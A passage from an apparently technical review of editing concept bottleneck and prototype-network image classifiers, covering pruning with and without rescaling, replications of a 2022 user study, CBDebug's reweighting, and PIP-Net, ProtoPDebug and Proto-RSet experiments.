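Pruning alone lowers both scores. With rescaling, the total weight stays the same, so the score rises only if the remaining concepts fit the picture better than the deleted one. The keyboard's score rises and the bird's falls slightly, which matches the finding that performance on the other classes didn't drop. If someone had deleted "keys" instead, the keyboard's score would have fallen to 0.24 even after rescaling.

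Rescaling can also favour the edited class regardless of which concept someone deletes, as in the earlier example with tables and beds. Random pruning is a good control for this because it removed as many concepts as the users did from the same lists, presumably with the same rescaling. It gained nothing on average, so the users' lead of 11.5 points over random pruning must come mostly from which concepts they chose. The controlled experiment had no such control, so the user study is stronger on this point.

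### How much help the volunteers had

The researchers told the volunteers which class to edit and had already narrowed the list to ten concepts. Someone responsible for a model in use would first have to notice that it fails on keyboards, perhaps without any images from the place where it fails. At ten concepts per class, the study's five-class models had 50 concepts to read, and a model with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have 10,000.

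The faults were also unusually simple. In each model, one class appeared with the same extra thing in every training picture and without it in every test picture. Deleting whatever looks unrelated to the class works well under those conditions, and the instructions suggested doing so. A program could apply the same rule by comparing each concept's name with the class name and deleting the least similar concepts. The study didn't include such a baseline, so it shows that people choose better than chance but not that the task needed a person.

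The rule can also harm a model that has no planted fault. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, researchers reviewed a linear concept model for CIFAR-10 and marked 13 concepts that seemed clearly irrelevant to their classes, such as "ruminant" for birds and "fender" for dogs. Setting their contributions to zero lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so whatever these concepts actually detected was still useful. The researchers don't mention rescaling, so part of the drop may come from the lost weight. Still, a volunteer following the user study's instructions would probably have marked many of the same concepts.

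### The replication

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated both editing experiments and tested three claims from the original paper. Their results generally supported the claims that post-hoc models keep most of the original network's accuracy and that people can build them without labelled concept images. They could not reproduce the third claim, which was about global editing.

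In the attempted replication, every kind of pruning lowered the models' average accuracy, from 82.2% before editing to 73.3% after the users' edits, 74.1% after random pruning and 74.7% after greedy pruning. The users took 36.6 seconds on average, about as long as the original volunteers, so haste doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

When Midavaine and colleagues deleted the known faulty concept themselves, accuracy barely changed, rising from 86.37% to 86.39% with pruning alone and to 86.38% with pruning and rescaling. Pruning alone corrected a net of about one prediction in 5,000.

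Furby and colleagues later misreported these results in a review of earlier studies. They write that another team repeated the study of human-guided pruning, but they describe only the positive result, that users beat random pruning and came close to greedy pruning and fine-tuning. In the replication, users did slightly worse than random pruning. Their account is generous even to the original study, where users were more than ten points behind fine-tuning on the shifted class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication on their code page as "a very detailed study".

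### Users, data or code

Bad choices by the new participants cannot fully explain the result. Greedy pruning, which selects deletions by their effect on accuracy and needs no human judgement, lost 7.5 points. The experiment with known concepts involved no participants and also failed to show a gain.

The replicators' code, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by dgcnz, runs the known-concept experiment on six shifts, whereas the original had ten. *PCBM Metashift*, a published collection of images prepared for this experiment, lists six shifts, two with beds and four with tables. If these are the six the replicators used, the selection doesn't explain the failure. In the original experiment, pruning improved results on these six by an average of 2.0 points and rescaling by 9.7, about as much as on all ten.

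The two studies probably measured different things, which would explain part of the gap. The replicators' unedited models scored 82.2% and 86.4%, far above the original 62.0% and 65.6% for the shifted class, but the 82.2% is close to the original 80.3% for all five classes. If the replicators measured all five classes, a gain of 9.7 points on one class would appear as a gain of about 1.9 points. They found a gain of a hundredth of a point, so averaging over five classes isn't enough to explain the result.

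That leaves the models and the code. The original code came without instructions for the editing experiments, and Midavaine and colleagues report that some code and details were missing, so they had to write some of the missing parts themselves. Their editing script uses a configuration named after CLIP's ResNet50, while the original paper describes the network in the known-concept experiment as one trained on ImageNet. A model built on a different network, or fitted with a weaker penalty on its weights, might put very little weight on the concept "dog". Deleting the concept would then change little. That result would show that the fault wasn't in that weight, but it would be weak evidence about whether an edit can repair a fault that is in the edited weight.

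The user study needs another explanation because its edits changed a great deal. Pruning CLIP concepts without rescaling would produce the replicators' pattern, since every deletion would lower the shifted class's score and greedy pruning could only limit the loss. If the figures cover all five classes and the other four held steady, the shifted class lost about 44 points after the users' edits, which is plausible if each user removed three or four of its largest weights without replacing them. This would reconcile the two studies, but nothing confirms it. It also doesn't explain why the users' choices did no better than random ones, since removing concepts that don't fit the class should have done the least damage. Other researchers can't easily check what the participants deleted, because data protection law prevented the replicators from publishing the responses.

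### A third attempt

In 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reran the known-concept experiment on what appear to be the same six shifts, pruning without rescaling. The paper compares two last layers, each limited to about ten concepts per class. One is the usual linear layer, and the other learns a curve for each concept, showing how the class's score changes with the concept's value, and adds the curves.

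With the linear layer, accuracy over all five classes fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, dropping in five of the six cases and staying the same in the other. With the curves, it fell from 84.8% to 83.1%. The most extreme result came from the model whose training images showed beds with cats and whose test images showed beds with dogs. After the researchers pruned "cat", the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while accuracy on every other class held steady or improved.

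They conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cats. Yet before the edit it recognised 78% of the beds in pictures selected for having dogs. It may have treated the dogs as partial cats. Alternatively, the result may reflect the general drop in score that pruning causes when a concept's average value is above zero. CLIP would give even an empty bed a positive value for "cat", so pruning that concept could push the score for "bed" below those of other classes in all pictures, whether or not the model was using cats to recognise beds.

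The curves avoid this because the method makes each one average zero over the training images, so deleting one doesn't change the class's average score. Part of the curves' advantage may therefore come from this centring, which a linear model could also have. An editor could delete the weight of "cat" for "bed", multiply it by the average value of "cat" in training, and add the result to the constant for "bed". This requires one stored average per concept, but not the training images. None of the three teams describes trying it. Even with the curves, the edit brought no overall benefit. In the same case, accuracy on beds fell from 87% to 82%, and the average over all five classes stayed level only because keyboards gained as much.

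The three attempts got different results for the simplest edit, deleting one known concept. Pruning alone helped a little in the original, did nothing in the replication and did considerable harm in the third. Since the teams used different networks, sparsity settings and measures, the disagreement is more a sign that the outcome depends on details the original paper doesn't specify than a refutation. Only two of the teams tried pruning with rescaling; one got a clear gain and the other got none. Tests in which users chose the concepts themselves produced one clear success and one clear failure. Enouen and Galhotra, whose later test also gave less encouraging results for deletion alone, retrain the model after deleting a concept.

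### The comparison nobody has made

Yuksekgonul and colleagues present global edits as potentially more efficient than local interventions, but no one in their study made a local intervention. They compared the volunteers' edits with random deletions, greedy deletions and fine-tuning. The replication kept the same comparisons, except that its summary of the survey omits fine-tuning. Furby and colleagues studied only local interventions. Because the two lines of work differ in their tasks, models, participants and measures, comparing 34 seconds per model with the time someone spends on a slider doesn't show which correction is better.

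The arithmetic behind the efficiency argument is still reasonable. Suppose a global edit takes 34 seconds and corrects one image in ten, as it roughly did for the shifted class, while a local intervention takes 10 seconds and corrects the prediction half the time. Correcting one image locally then takes 20 seconds on average, so the global edit saves time once the model has to classify more than 17 images of that class. The local figures are invented, but the conclusion isn't sensitive to them, because the time spent on local interventions grows with the number of images and the time spent on a global edit does not. The calculation also favors local interventions, since it leaves out the time needed to find the wrong predictions. However, it assumes that the global edit works, which the replication puts in doubt.

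A comparison of the two corrections on the nine MetaShift models would unfairly favor global editing, because the models' faults lie mainly in their weights, which a local intervention cannot repair. Local intervention is also difficult when concept values are computed from CLIP, because a user who sees 0.12 for "whiskers" has no obvious true value to enter instead. Local intervention would probably have the advantage in a model that has sensible weights but often fails to detect its concepts, as the experiment with cartoon robots suggests.

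A useful experiment would include both kinds of fault without telling participants which one they faced. It would randomly assign people to edit weights, correct concept values or choose either method, and give each group the same amount of time. The edited models would then be tested on new images of every class. The group given the choice would be the most informative, because editors in practice must first work out whether the error lies in the concept values or in the weights.

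## Deleting concepts with and without retraining: a test with six users

In the 2022 user study, volunteers improved nine faulty models by deleting concepts, without any retraining. Enouen and Galhotra presented a study at ICLR 2026 in which people also deleted concepts from post-hoc models, but there deletion alone lowered accuracy on the hardest images. Accuracy rose well above its starting point only when the researchers also used the deletions to reweight the training images and retrained the model.

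Six computer science graduate students each marked spurious concepts in four models. Two were post-hoc models, which use text concepts with values from CLIP. The other two were PIP-Nets, whose concepts are small learned image patches, such as a piece of bamboo. One model of each kind was trained on Waterbirds and the other on a version of MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue is whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. The researchers trained every model three times from different random starts, so two students edited each trained copy.

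For a PIP-Net, the students looked at the ten patches that most strongly activated each concept. For a post-hoc model, they read the names of all the concepts it used and marked those that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction". The instructions warned them that possibly spurious concepts had been deliberately added to the list. The post-hoc models used roughly 10 to 30 concepts and the PIP-Nets 100 to 200.

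The concepts in the post-hoc model for Waterbirds came from a list of 533. The list contained general words for textures, places and objects, as well as descriptions of birds, such as "hooked seabird beak". Enouen and Galhotra added the bird descriptions because the general words did not separate the two kinds of bird well. A model limited to the general words might have learned only spurious concepts, and users would then have deleted all of them.

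### Deletion alone

The table gives worst-group accuracy ± standard deviation. The deviation is across the three trained copies for the original models and across the six students' sessions for the rest.

| Version of the model | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 |
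| Concepts deleted | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 55.0% ± 2.6 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 |
| Deleted, then retrained as usual | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 53.3% ± 2.1 | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 |
| Retrained with reweighted images | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 |
| Retrained with altered images | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 55.6% ± 3.3 | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 86.3% ± 4.5 |
| Full method (CBDebug) | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 |

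Deletion raised the PIP-Nets' accuracy by about 2.5 points on each task and lowered the post-hoc models' accuracy by 11.9 and 10.6 points. The size of these drops is uncertain because both are less than twice their standard errors. Deleting concepts from the post-hoc models usually lowered accuracy, but the results varied widely between edits. Accuracy can't go below zero, so a mean of 13.9% with a standard deviation of 15.8 is possible only if at least one student's edit ended at about 29% or higher, above the original average.

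*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* later reported a similar result. The researchers trained a linear concept model on Waterbirds using the same 533 concepts, and sorted its concepts into birds and backgrounds themselves. Deleting the background concepts lowered average accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background from 67.8% to 50.0%. Refitting the model on the bird concepts raised it to 71.6%. Accuracy on waterbirds over land, the worst group, fell from 22.1% to zero after deletion and rose to 35.2% after refitting, close to the 33.2% that Enouen and Galhotra got from ordinary retraining.

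The detailed figures for the deletion look wrong, though. They show the edited model getting every bird right on its usual background and every bird wrong on the other one. A model could do that only by sorting the pictures perfectly by background, and this one had just lost its background concepts. The researchers say the collapse happened because deletion left the model with no useful signal, but such a model would give every picture the same label. That would also produce an average of 50%, so the average may be right even if the breakdown is wrong.

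### From marked concepts to reweighted images

Enouen and Galhotra call their full method CBDebug. It first turns the user's marks into information about each training image. If the user has marked "sea" and "forest", the model computes the values of those two concepts for every training image. The list of values for image i, v_i, estimates how much sea and forest the image contains, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.

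Next, the method gives each image a weight so that these values no longer predict the class. It uses a technique from statistics that Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, developed for estimating the effect of a treatment when nobody assigned it at random. The idea is to compare the real data with a copy in which chance alone decides which values go with which class:

1. Pair each image's concept values v_i with its true class y_i.
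2. Make a second set by shuffling the classes among the images, which breaks any link between v and y.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. For a given pair, let η be its estimated probability that the pair came from the shuffled set.
4. Give image i the weight u_i = η / (1 − η).

A pairing that is rare in the real data but common after shuffling gets a high weight. Suppose the marked concepts detected land backgrounds perfectly. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land behind the bird. Shuffling would put a waterbird over land about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 times, while the real set has 56 such images. For these images, η is 825 / (825 + 56) and the weight is 825/56, or 14.7. Waterbirds over water would appear about 288 times after shuffling, compared with 1,057 times in the real set, so each gets a weight of 0.27.

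The weights in the experiment were milder. For one randomly chosen student's marks, waterbirds had an average weight of 7.1 over land and 0.6 over water, while landbirds had 1.1 over land and 2.9 over water. These weights changed the share of landbirds over land from 95% to about 88%, and the share of waterbirds over land from 5% to about 39%. Both shares would be 74% if the weights had fully broken the link between bird type and background. The method removed only about half of the gap between the two shares, probably because CLIP's values are a noisy measure of the background and the classifier that compares the two sets is imperfect. Arbour and colleagues prove that the errors of permutation weighting shrink as that classifier improves.

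Enouen and Galhotra chose this technique because it accepts several continuous values at once, whereas the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds needs each image assigned to a definite group. To keep the weights stable, Enouen and Galhotra trained the classifier on four-fifths of the data at a time, used it to weight the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over five shuffles.

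A few images with very large weights can still make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the images with low weights, which are the ones that fit the unwanted pattern. The probability of altering image i is

p_i = ((u_max − u_i) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights, and γ is usually 2. If the weights ran from 0 to 10, an image with a weight of 0.6 would be altered 88% of the time and one with 7.1 only 8% of the time. For a post-hoc model, altering means blending the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept, in a ratio of three to one. A waterbird over water might get some bamboo. For a PIP-Net, the method pastes in patches that activate marked concepts. The class label stays the same, so the model sees examples where the marked concept and the class disagree.

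The last step is to retrain on the weighted and altered images. This changes the whole network in a PIP-Net, but only the weights from concepts to labels in a post-hoc model.

CBDebug therefore needs the labelled training set but no images from the target domain. Its reweighting also depends on counterexamples, which Waterbirds contains but the training sets in the 2022 user study lacked.

### What retraining added

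Ordinary retraining after deletion brought the post-hoc model for MetaShift back to where it started and the one for Waterbirds slightly above. The concepts with the largest weights suggest that retraining didn't help more because the model replaced deleted background concepts with related ones, the same problem as deleting "dog" and getting "leash". For waterbirds, the original model's top five included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After deletion and ordinary retraining, the top five included "beach" and "water" instead. For landbirds, "bamboo" appeared after "forest" and "tree" had gone. Users had seen only the concepts the model was using, and the list of 533 included many other words for backgrounds.

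After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes all described birds. Enouen and Galhotra call these concepts more robust, but the waterbird list includes "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which are not obvious marks of a gull or an albatross. In the MetaShift model, "bird" became evidence for "cat". "Short snout" and "long snout" were both evidence for "dog", before and after retraining, so the concept values can't mean quite what their names suggest.

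In the post-hoc model for Waterbirds, the whole gain came from reweighting, which reached 55.6% accuracy on its own. Altering the images without reweighting left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that the method randomly picks which of the user's marked concepts to blend into an image, so a waterbird over water may get a picture of a lake. The PIP-Nets benefited more from combining reweighting with altered images. On Waterbirds, the full method gained 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 for reweighting alone and 3.6 for altering images alone. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for models of this kind, brought no gain on either task.

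It is harder to say how much of the improvement depended on the students, because Enouen and Galhotra did not test random marks, the most informative control in the 2022 study. They did compare CBDebug on PIP-Net with Learning from Failure, which needs no human feedback. That method uses the errors of a deliberately biased model to estimate which images break the unwanted pattern. It reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, slightly better than deletion by the students on both. CBDebug scored 4.0 points higher than Learning from Failure on Waterbirds and 1.3 points higher on MetaShift, but the MetaShift difference is well within the spread between sessions.

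### Disagreement between users, and a language model as the user

Two students marked each trained model, so Enouen and Galhotra could measure agreement. On image patches, it averaged 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. On text concepts, it averaged only 51.4% and 44.8%. They don't define the measure. If it is the share of concepts on which both students made the same choice, two people who each marked half the list at random would agree about 50% of the time. If it counts only the overlap between the concepts they marked, 51.4% is less alarming.

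The difference between the two kinds of concept is large either way. A patch shows users whether the model is relying on the bird or on the trees behind it. Users who see only a word such as "matted" or "lacelike" have to guess, because it could describe plumage or foliage.

Enouen and Galhotra point out that retraining worked well on average despite the disagreement. But the full method's results with the post-hoc model on Waterbirds varied by 16.2 points between sessions, which is a lot for someone who can make only one edit.

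They then replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old language model at the time. The prompt defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label only because of bias in the data. The model classified one concept at a time and marked more as spurious than the students had. This was cheap enough that they could add two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to tell blonde hair from dark hair, with gender as the spurious cue. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, and the spurious cues include rulers and ink marks. For ISIC, the table gives the AUC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50%.

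| Version of the post-hoc model | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 3.7 |
| Concepts deleted | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 79.6% ± 12.7 | 6.5% ± 9.1 | 41.7% ± 16.9 |
| Deleted, then retrained as usual | 38.0% ± 5.5 | 83.0% ± 2.2 | 22.2% ± 5.9 | 37.7% ± 5.9 |
| Retrained with reweighted images | 61.9% ± 15.8 | 84.1% ± 5.2 | 53.3% ± 5.3 | 52.6% ± 5.2 |
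| Full method (CBDebug) | 58.3% ± 6.0 | 87.5% ± 2.8 | 51.3% ± 3.9 | 58.0% ± 11.6 |

With the full method, the language model's marks worked about as well as the students' on the two tasks they shared, so spotting words for backgrounds may not need an expert. The result also weakens the case that human knowledge drove the gains, at least on tasks that need no expertise, such as telling a bird from a beach. Skin lesions would be a better test of expertise, but no dermatologist marked concepts for comparison, and the final AUC of 58% is not much better than guessing. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose by 42.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

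### Why deletion helped in 2022 and hurt here

Deletion hurt the post-hoc models but not the PIP-Nets. Enouen and Galhotra hypothesize that this is because a post-hoc model, with only 10 to 30 concepts, relies on the dominant shortcut and doesn't use other useful concepts, so little is left after deletion. In an earlier workshop version, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* (2025), they gave a related reason: deletion is not enough when the concept layer is incomplete or its concepts are entangled. They don't try to reconcile their result with the 2022 user study, so any explanations below that go beyond their hypothesis are inferences from the published designs and numbers.

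The number of concepts left after deletion can't fully explain the results, and their quality probably matters more. The bird classifier that Rao and colleagues edited had just ten concepts, and deleting the five that did not name birds raised its worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points without retraining. CLIP probably recognises the remaining concepts, such as "gull", "ducks" and "sparrow", well. Enouen and Galhotra's model was left with details such as "olive crown", and CLIP is known to be poor at fine-grained concepts.

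The lack of rescaling looks more important. Enouen and Galhotra describe deletion as setting weights to zero and don't mention adjusting the others. The volunteers' edits in 2022 were probably rescaled, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues never say so. Without rescaling, deleting concepts can bias the bird model towards one class. Its five heaviest concepts for "waterbird" were "hooked seabird beak", "sea", "harbor", "lake" and "gull-like body". For "landbird" they were "olive crown", "tree-clinging-like body", "forest", "olive upper tail" and "tree". Suppose every weight is 1 and every concept has a value of about 0.2, since CLIP's values typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Both classes then score about 1.0. Deleting the backgrounds removes three concepts from "waterbird" and two from "landbird", so their scores fall to about 0.4 and 0.6. The model would then favour "landbird" in nearly every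 picture. Rescaling would multiply the remaining weights by 5/2 for "waterbird" and 5/3 for "landbird", which would bring both scores back to about 1.0.

A student who also distrusted the two olive concepts would leave "landbird" with 0.2, and the same model would then favour "waterbird". Small disagreements about which concepts to mark could therefore push a model in opposite directions, which would explain the wide spread between sessions.

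The results with GPT-3.5-turbo fit this explanation. On CelebA, average accuracy after deletion was 19.9%. A model that had only lost its information would be right about half the time if it guessed between two hair colours, so the edited models must have been giving the rarer answer for almost everyone. On Waterbirds, all three edited models had close to zero accuracy on their worst group, but their average accuracy was 64.6% with a deviation of 20.7 points. That could happen if two of them labelled nearly every bird a landbird, the more common class, and the third labelled most of them waterbirds.

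*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* provides a clearer case. Besides the linear model, the researchers edited one that learns a curve for each concept. After they deleted its background concepts, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 97.7% on landbirds over water but fell from 89.3% to 36.1% on waterbirds over water. The model now answered "landbird" most of the time. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration in models with few concepts. The method first centres the curves but then shifts each one to start at zero, so deleting a curve can still change a class's average score.

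The same example shows how much the choice of accuracy measure matters. The 2022 study mainly reported accuracy on the one class that users edited. A similar measure here, accuracy on landbirds over water alone, would show a gain of almost 40 points. Worst-group accuracy instead captures the loss on waterbirds over land, where accuracy fell from 34.9% to 11.7%. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the volunteers' edits in 2022 left accuracy on the other four classes almost unchanged.

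Two more differences concern what users could delete. The 2022 users saw the ten highest-weighted concepts for one of five classes and removed fewer than four on average, for that class only. The students saw the whole list, and their deletions applied to both classes. They could therefore do more damage, and with only two classes, any general loss for one is a gain for the other. However, neither difference is enough to make deletion fail. Rao and colleagues also deleted concepts for both classes, and GPT-3.5-turbo deleted more concepts than the students but did worse than them only on Waterbirds, and better on MetaShift.

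If lost balance between the classes is the main cause, deletion would have worked better with rescaling, which needs no images. This is still untested on these models. Midavaine and colleagues found that rescaling made no difference, but pruning alone had changed almost nothing in their experiment. Applying the students' marks again with rescaling would be a quick test, because it requires no new participants or training. Rescaling could restore the balance between "waterbird" and "landbird", but it could not add a useful concept that the original model had ignored. Any remaining gap between the rescaled models and CBDebug would show how much of the improvement depends on retraining.

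## Editing models that compare images with learned examples

The six students who edited bird and pet classifiers agreed far more often about image patches than about words. Prototype networks are concept models that use image patches as their concepts and need no list of concept names. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019.

A prototype network classifies an image in three steps. A neural network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. The model then compares every region with each of its learned patches, which are also vectors. In the form that Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, use, the similarity between a patch p and a region q is

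log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant. The image's value for a patch is the highest similarity found anywhere in the grid. Finally, a linear layer multiplies these values by weights and adds them up into a score for each class.

A user can see what a patch stands for by looking at the training images that match it best. If the patch matches branches instead of birds, the user can set its weight to zero, which is the same pruning as in a post-hoc model.

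In ProtoPNet, each patch belongs to one class. PIP-Net, the design that Enouen and Galhotra's six students edited, lets classes share patches and allows no negative weights. If PIP-Net finds no relevant patch, every class scores zero and the model makes no prediction.

### Deleting patches from medical models

The clearest success for plain deletion comes from Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. They trained a PIP-Net to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on a dataset with a known flaw, in which half of the benign images contain a coloured calibration chart and none of the malignant ones do. To test whether the model relied on the charts, they pasted charts into the malignant test images.

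They then looked for patches that matched the charts, using existing outlines that mark where the charts are. They found 43 and set all their weights to zero, without any retraining:

| Test images | Right before deletion | Right after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Benign with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant with a chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

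Overall accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, so it would not have revealed either the fault or the repair. In one malignant image with a pasted chart, the "benign" score fell from 271.7 to 0.2, while the "malignant" score stayed at 48.1.

Deletion probably worked without rescaling because a PIP-Net's value for a patch is close to zero when the patch is absent. Removing a chart patch therefore changes little in images without charts. Post-hoc models built on CLIP lack this property, which may help explain why deletion improved the students' PIP-Nets but damaged their post-hoc models.

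The same edit had a different result on hip X-rays. Of the 42 patches that counted towards "fracture", 20 appeared only in a view that hospitals take in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. These patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture. After Nauta and colleagues deleted all 20 patches, the model gave no answer for roughly half of the images with that view.

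They take this as proof that the model had been relying on the view. But a patch that appears in only one view might also show what a fracture looks like from that angle, and deleting it would then remove real evidence. They don't report how the edit changed accuracy on hip X-rays. The damage was at least visible, since a missing answer is easier to notice than a guess.

Nauta and colleagues write that clinicians could debug a model this way, but no clinician chose the deletions in either case. A trauma surgeon helped the team judge whether the patches in the fracture models made medical sense. Geerdink (2025), one of the team, later wrote that PIP-Net's practical effectiveness in medical work remained unexplored, and described an interface meant to change that. PIP-Net also doesn't always produce a model worth editing. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that a PIP-Net trained on chest X-rays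 with 14 possible labels gave meaningful predictions for only two.

### Retraining against forbidden patches

The skin model had other useful patches, but Bontempelli and colleagues argue that a network with a strong shortcut often has none. They trained a ProtoPNet with two patches per bird species on pictures in which some species always appeared with a coloured square. For one species, both patches had learned the square, so deleting them would have left that species with no patches. When they added a training penalty to keep the two patches different, one learned the square and the other learned something useless. Retraining the patches after a deletion doesn't solve the problem, because a remaining patch can learn the square again.

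Their method, ProtoPDebug, therefore keeps a record of what the user rejected. For each patch, the user looks at the training images that match it best and marks any match that falls on something irrelevant. ProtoPDebug cuts out the marked region and adds it to a list of forbidden examples, either for one class or for all. It then retrains the model with an extra penalty:

usual loss + λ × (average over classes of the highest similarity between any of the class's patches and any of its forbidden examples)

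With ε set to 10⁻⁸, as in the paper, a patch identical to a forbidden example has a similarity of 18.4. At a distance of 0.1 the similarity is 4.6, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.7. The penalty is therefore strongest for patches that nearly match the forbidden region, and it continues to apply during later training. A second, optional term rewards closeness between patches and examples the user approved. The cycle repeats until the user finds nothing to reject.

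ProtoPDebug needs the training images and a round of retraining, but no images from the target domain. In a first test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three of five bird species and left the test images clean. Given one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean images. An earlier method, which needs someone to outline the relevant pixels, did worse even with outlines for every training image. The researchers supplied all the feedback themselves, before training began.

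The final version of the paper, which Bontempelli and colleagues presented at ICLR 2023, adds an experiment with real users. It used 20 bird species that the network tended to recognise by their backgrounds, and corrected the five worst. Each round involved ten people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, who needed no knowledge of birds. They judged whether each highlighted region covered part of the bird or only background, which took about six seconds per image. If at least 80% answered "background", the region became a forbidden example.

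Participants agreed with each other 96% of the time. They rejected 19 of 97 regions in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second, and 3 of 78 in the third. The average F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Two species gained 0.26 each, and the other three gained 0.06 or less. The paper gives no results for the 15 species that nobody corrected, so readers can't tell whether the model became less accurate on them.

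In the first version of the paper, from May 2022, Bontempelli and colleagues described no participants and reported a smaller gain, from 0.56 to 0.62. The starting scores are the same in both versions. The larger gain in the later version might come from better feedback, other changes to the set-up or chance, and a single series of rounds isn't enough to tell these apart.

The last experiment was closer to a real change of domain. The model had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the training and test images came from different collections. Lab members gave the feedback and rejected only obvious mistakes, such as matches on arms or outside the body. After four rounds, F1 had risen from 0.26 to 0.54.

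ProtoPDebug improved the model, but the final version was still poor. If the F1 score is an average over the two classes, a model that called every test image positive would get 0.26, and one that guessed at random would get 0.49. The original model called too many images positive, so ProtoPDebug seems to have turned a model that had failed completely into one slightly better than guessing. The approved examples helped, since F1 ended at 0.40 without them.

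### Choosing from all the good last layers

Retraining after every objection makes editing slow. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid this retraining by computing in advance a set of last layers that fit the training data almost equally well. A Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is within a chosen limit of the best. Their tool, Proto-RSet, keeps the network and its patches fixed, so only the weights from patches to classes can vary.

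With everything else fixed, the training loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights w, with its lowest point at some w*. Close to that point, the loss is approximately

loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of curvatures. Donnelly and colleagues usually accept any loss up to 10% above the minimum. The acceptable weights then fill an ellipsoid centred on w*, which is long in directions where the loss rises slowly and short where it rises fast.

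Deleting patch j means setting w_j = 0. The weights that satisfy this form a plane, which cuts the ellipsoid in a smaller ellipsoid. Every point in the smaller ellipsoid is a model that ignores the patch and still fits the training data well, and the centre is the best of these models. If the plane misses the original ellipsoid, every acceptable model uses the patch, and the user gets a warning.

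A small example shows why the other weights change. Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 2.0 on a dog patch and 1.5 on a flat-top patch, and H has ones on its diagonal and h elsewhere. The number h is large when the two patches tend to appear in the same images. If the dog weight changes by a and the flat-top weight by b, the loss rises by

½ (a² + 2hab + b²)

Deletion sets a to −2. The loss then rises least when b = 2h, by 2(1 − h²). If h is 0.8, the flat-top weight increases from 1.5 to 3.1 and the loss rises by 0.72, compared with 2 if the weight had stayed at 1.5. If h is 0.3, even the best adjustment raises the loss by 1.82. With a limit of 1 on this rise, Proto-RSet would allow the first deletion and warn against the second.

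Unlike rescaling, Proto-RSet gives most of the lost weight to patches that can replace the deleted one. In one of the bird models, deleting a single patch for the least auklet, a small seabird, raised another patch's weight from 5.0 to 9.0. This in effect approximates refitting the last layer, much as Hu and colleagues' influence functions do. It also depends on curvatures computed from the training images, so preparing the tool requires those images, although the user needs no data while editing.

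For an ordinary bird model with 2,000 patches and 200 classes, the full curvature matrix would take up an impractical 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues let each patch count only towards its own class, which shrinks the matrix to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives figures eight times as large, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.) Preparing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and each deletion then took at most a few seconds. Accuracy held up when they deleted as many as 100 random patches. Refitting the last layer after each deletion could also preserve accuracy, so the main advantage of their method is speed.

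### Thirty-one people removing coloured squares

To test the tool with users, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and left the images of 100 other species unmarked. Participants recruited through Prolific then looked through the model's 1,509 patches and deleted those that focused entirely on a square.

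Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20. These had either found fewer than a tenth of the 27 patches that were clearly faulty or deleted more than two patches taken from images without a square. The remaining 31 deleted 80.8 patches on average and needed 33.6 minutes in all. The researchers then gave the same deletions to three other methods. The table shows averages with standard deviations across participants:

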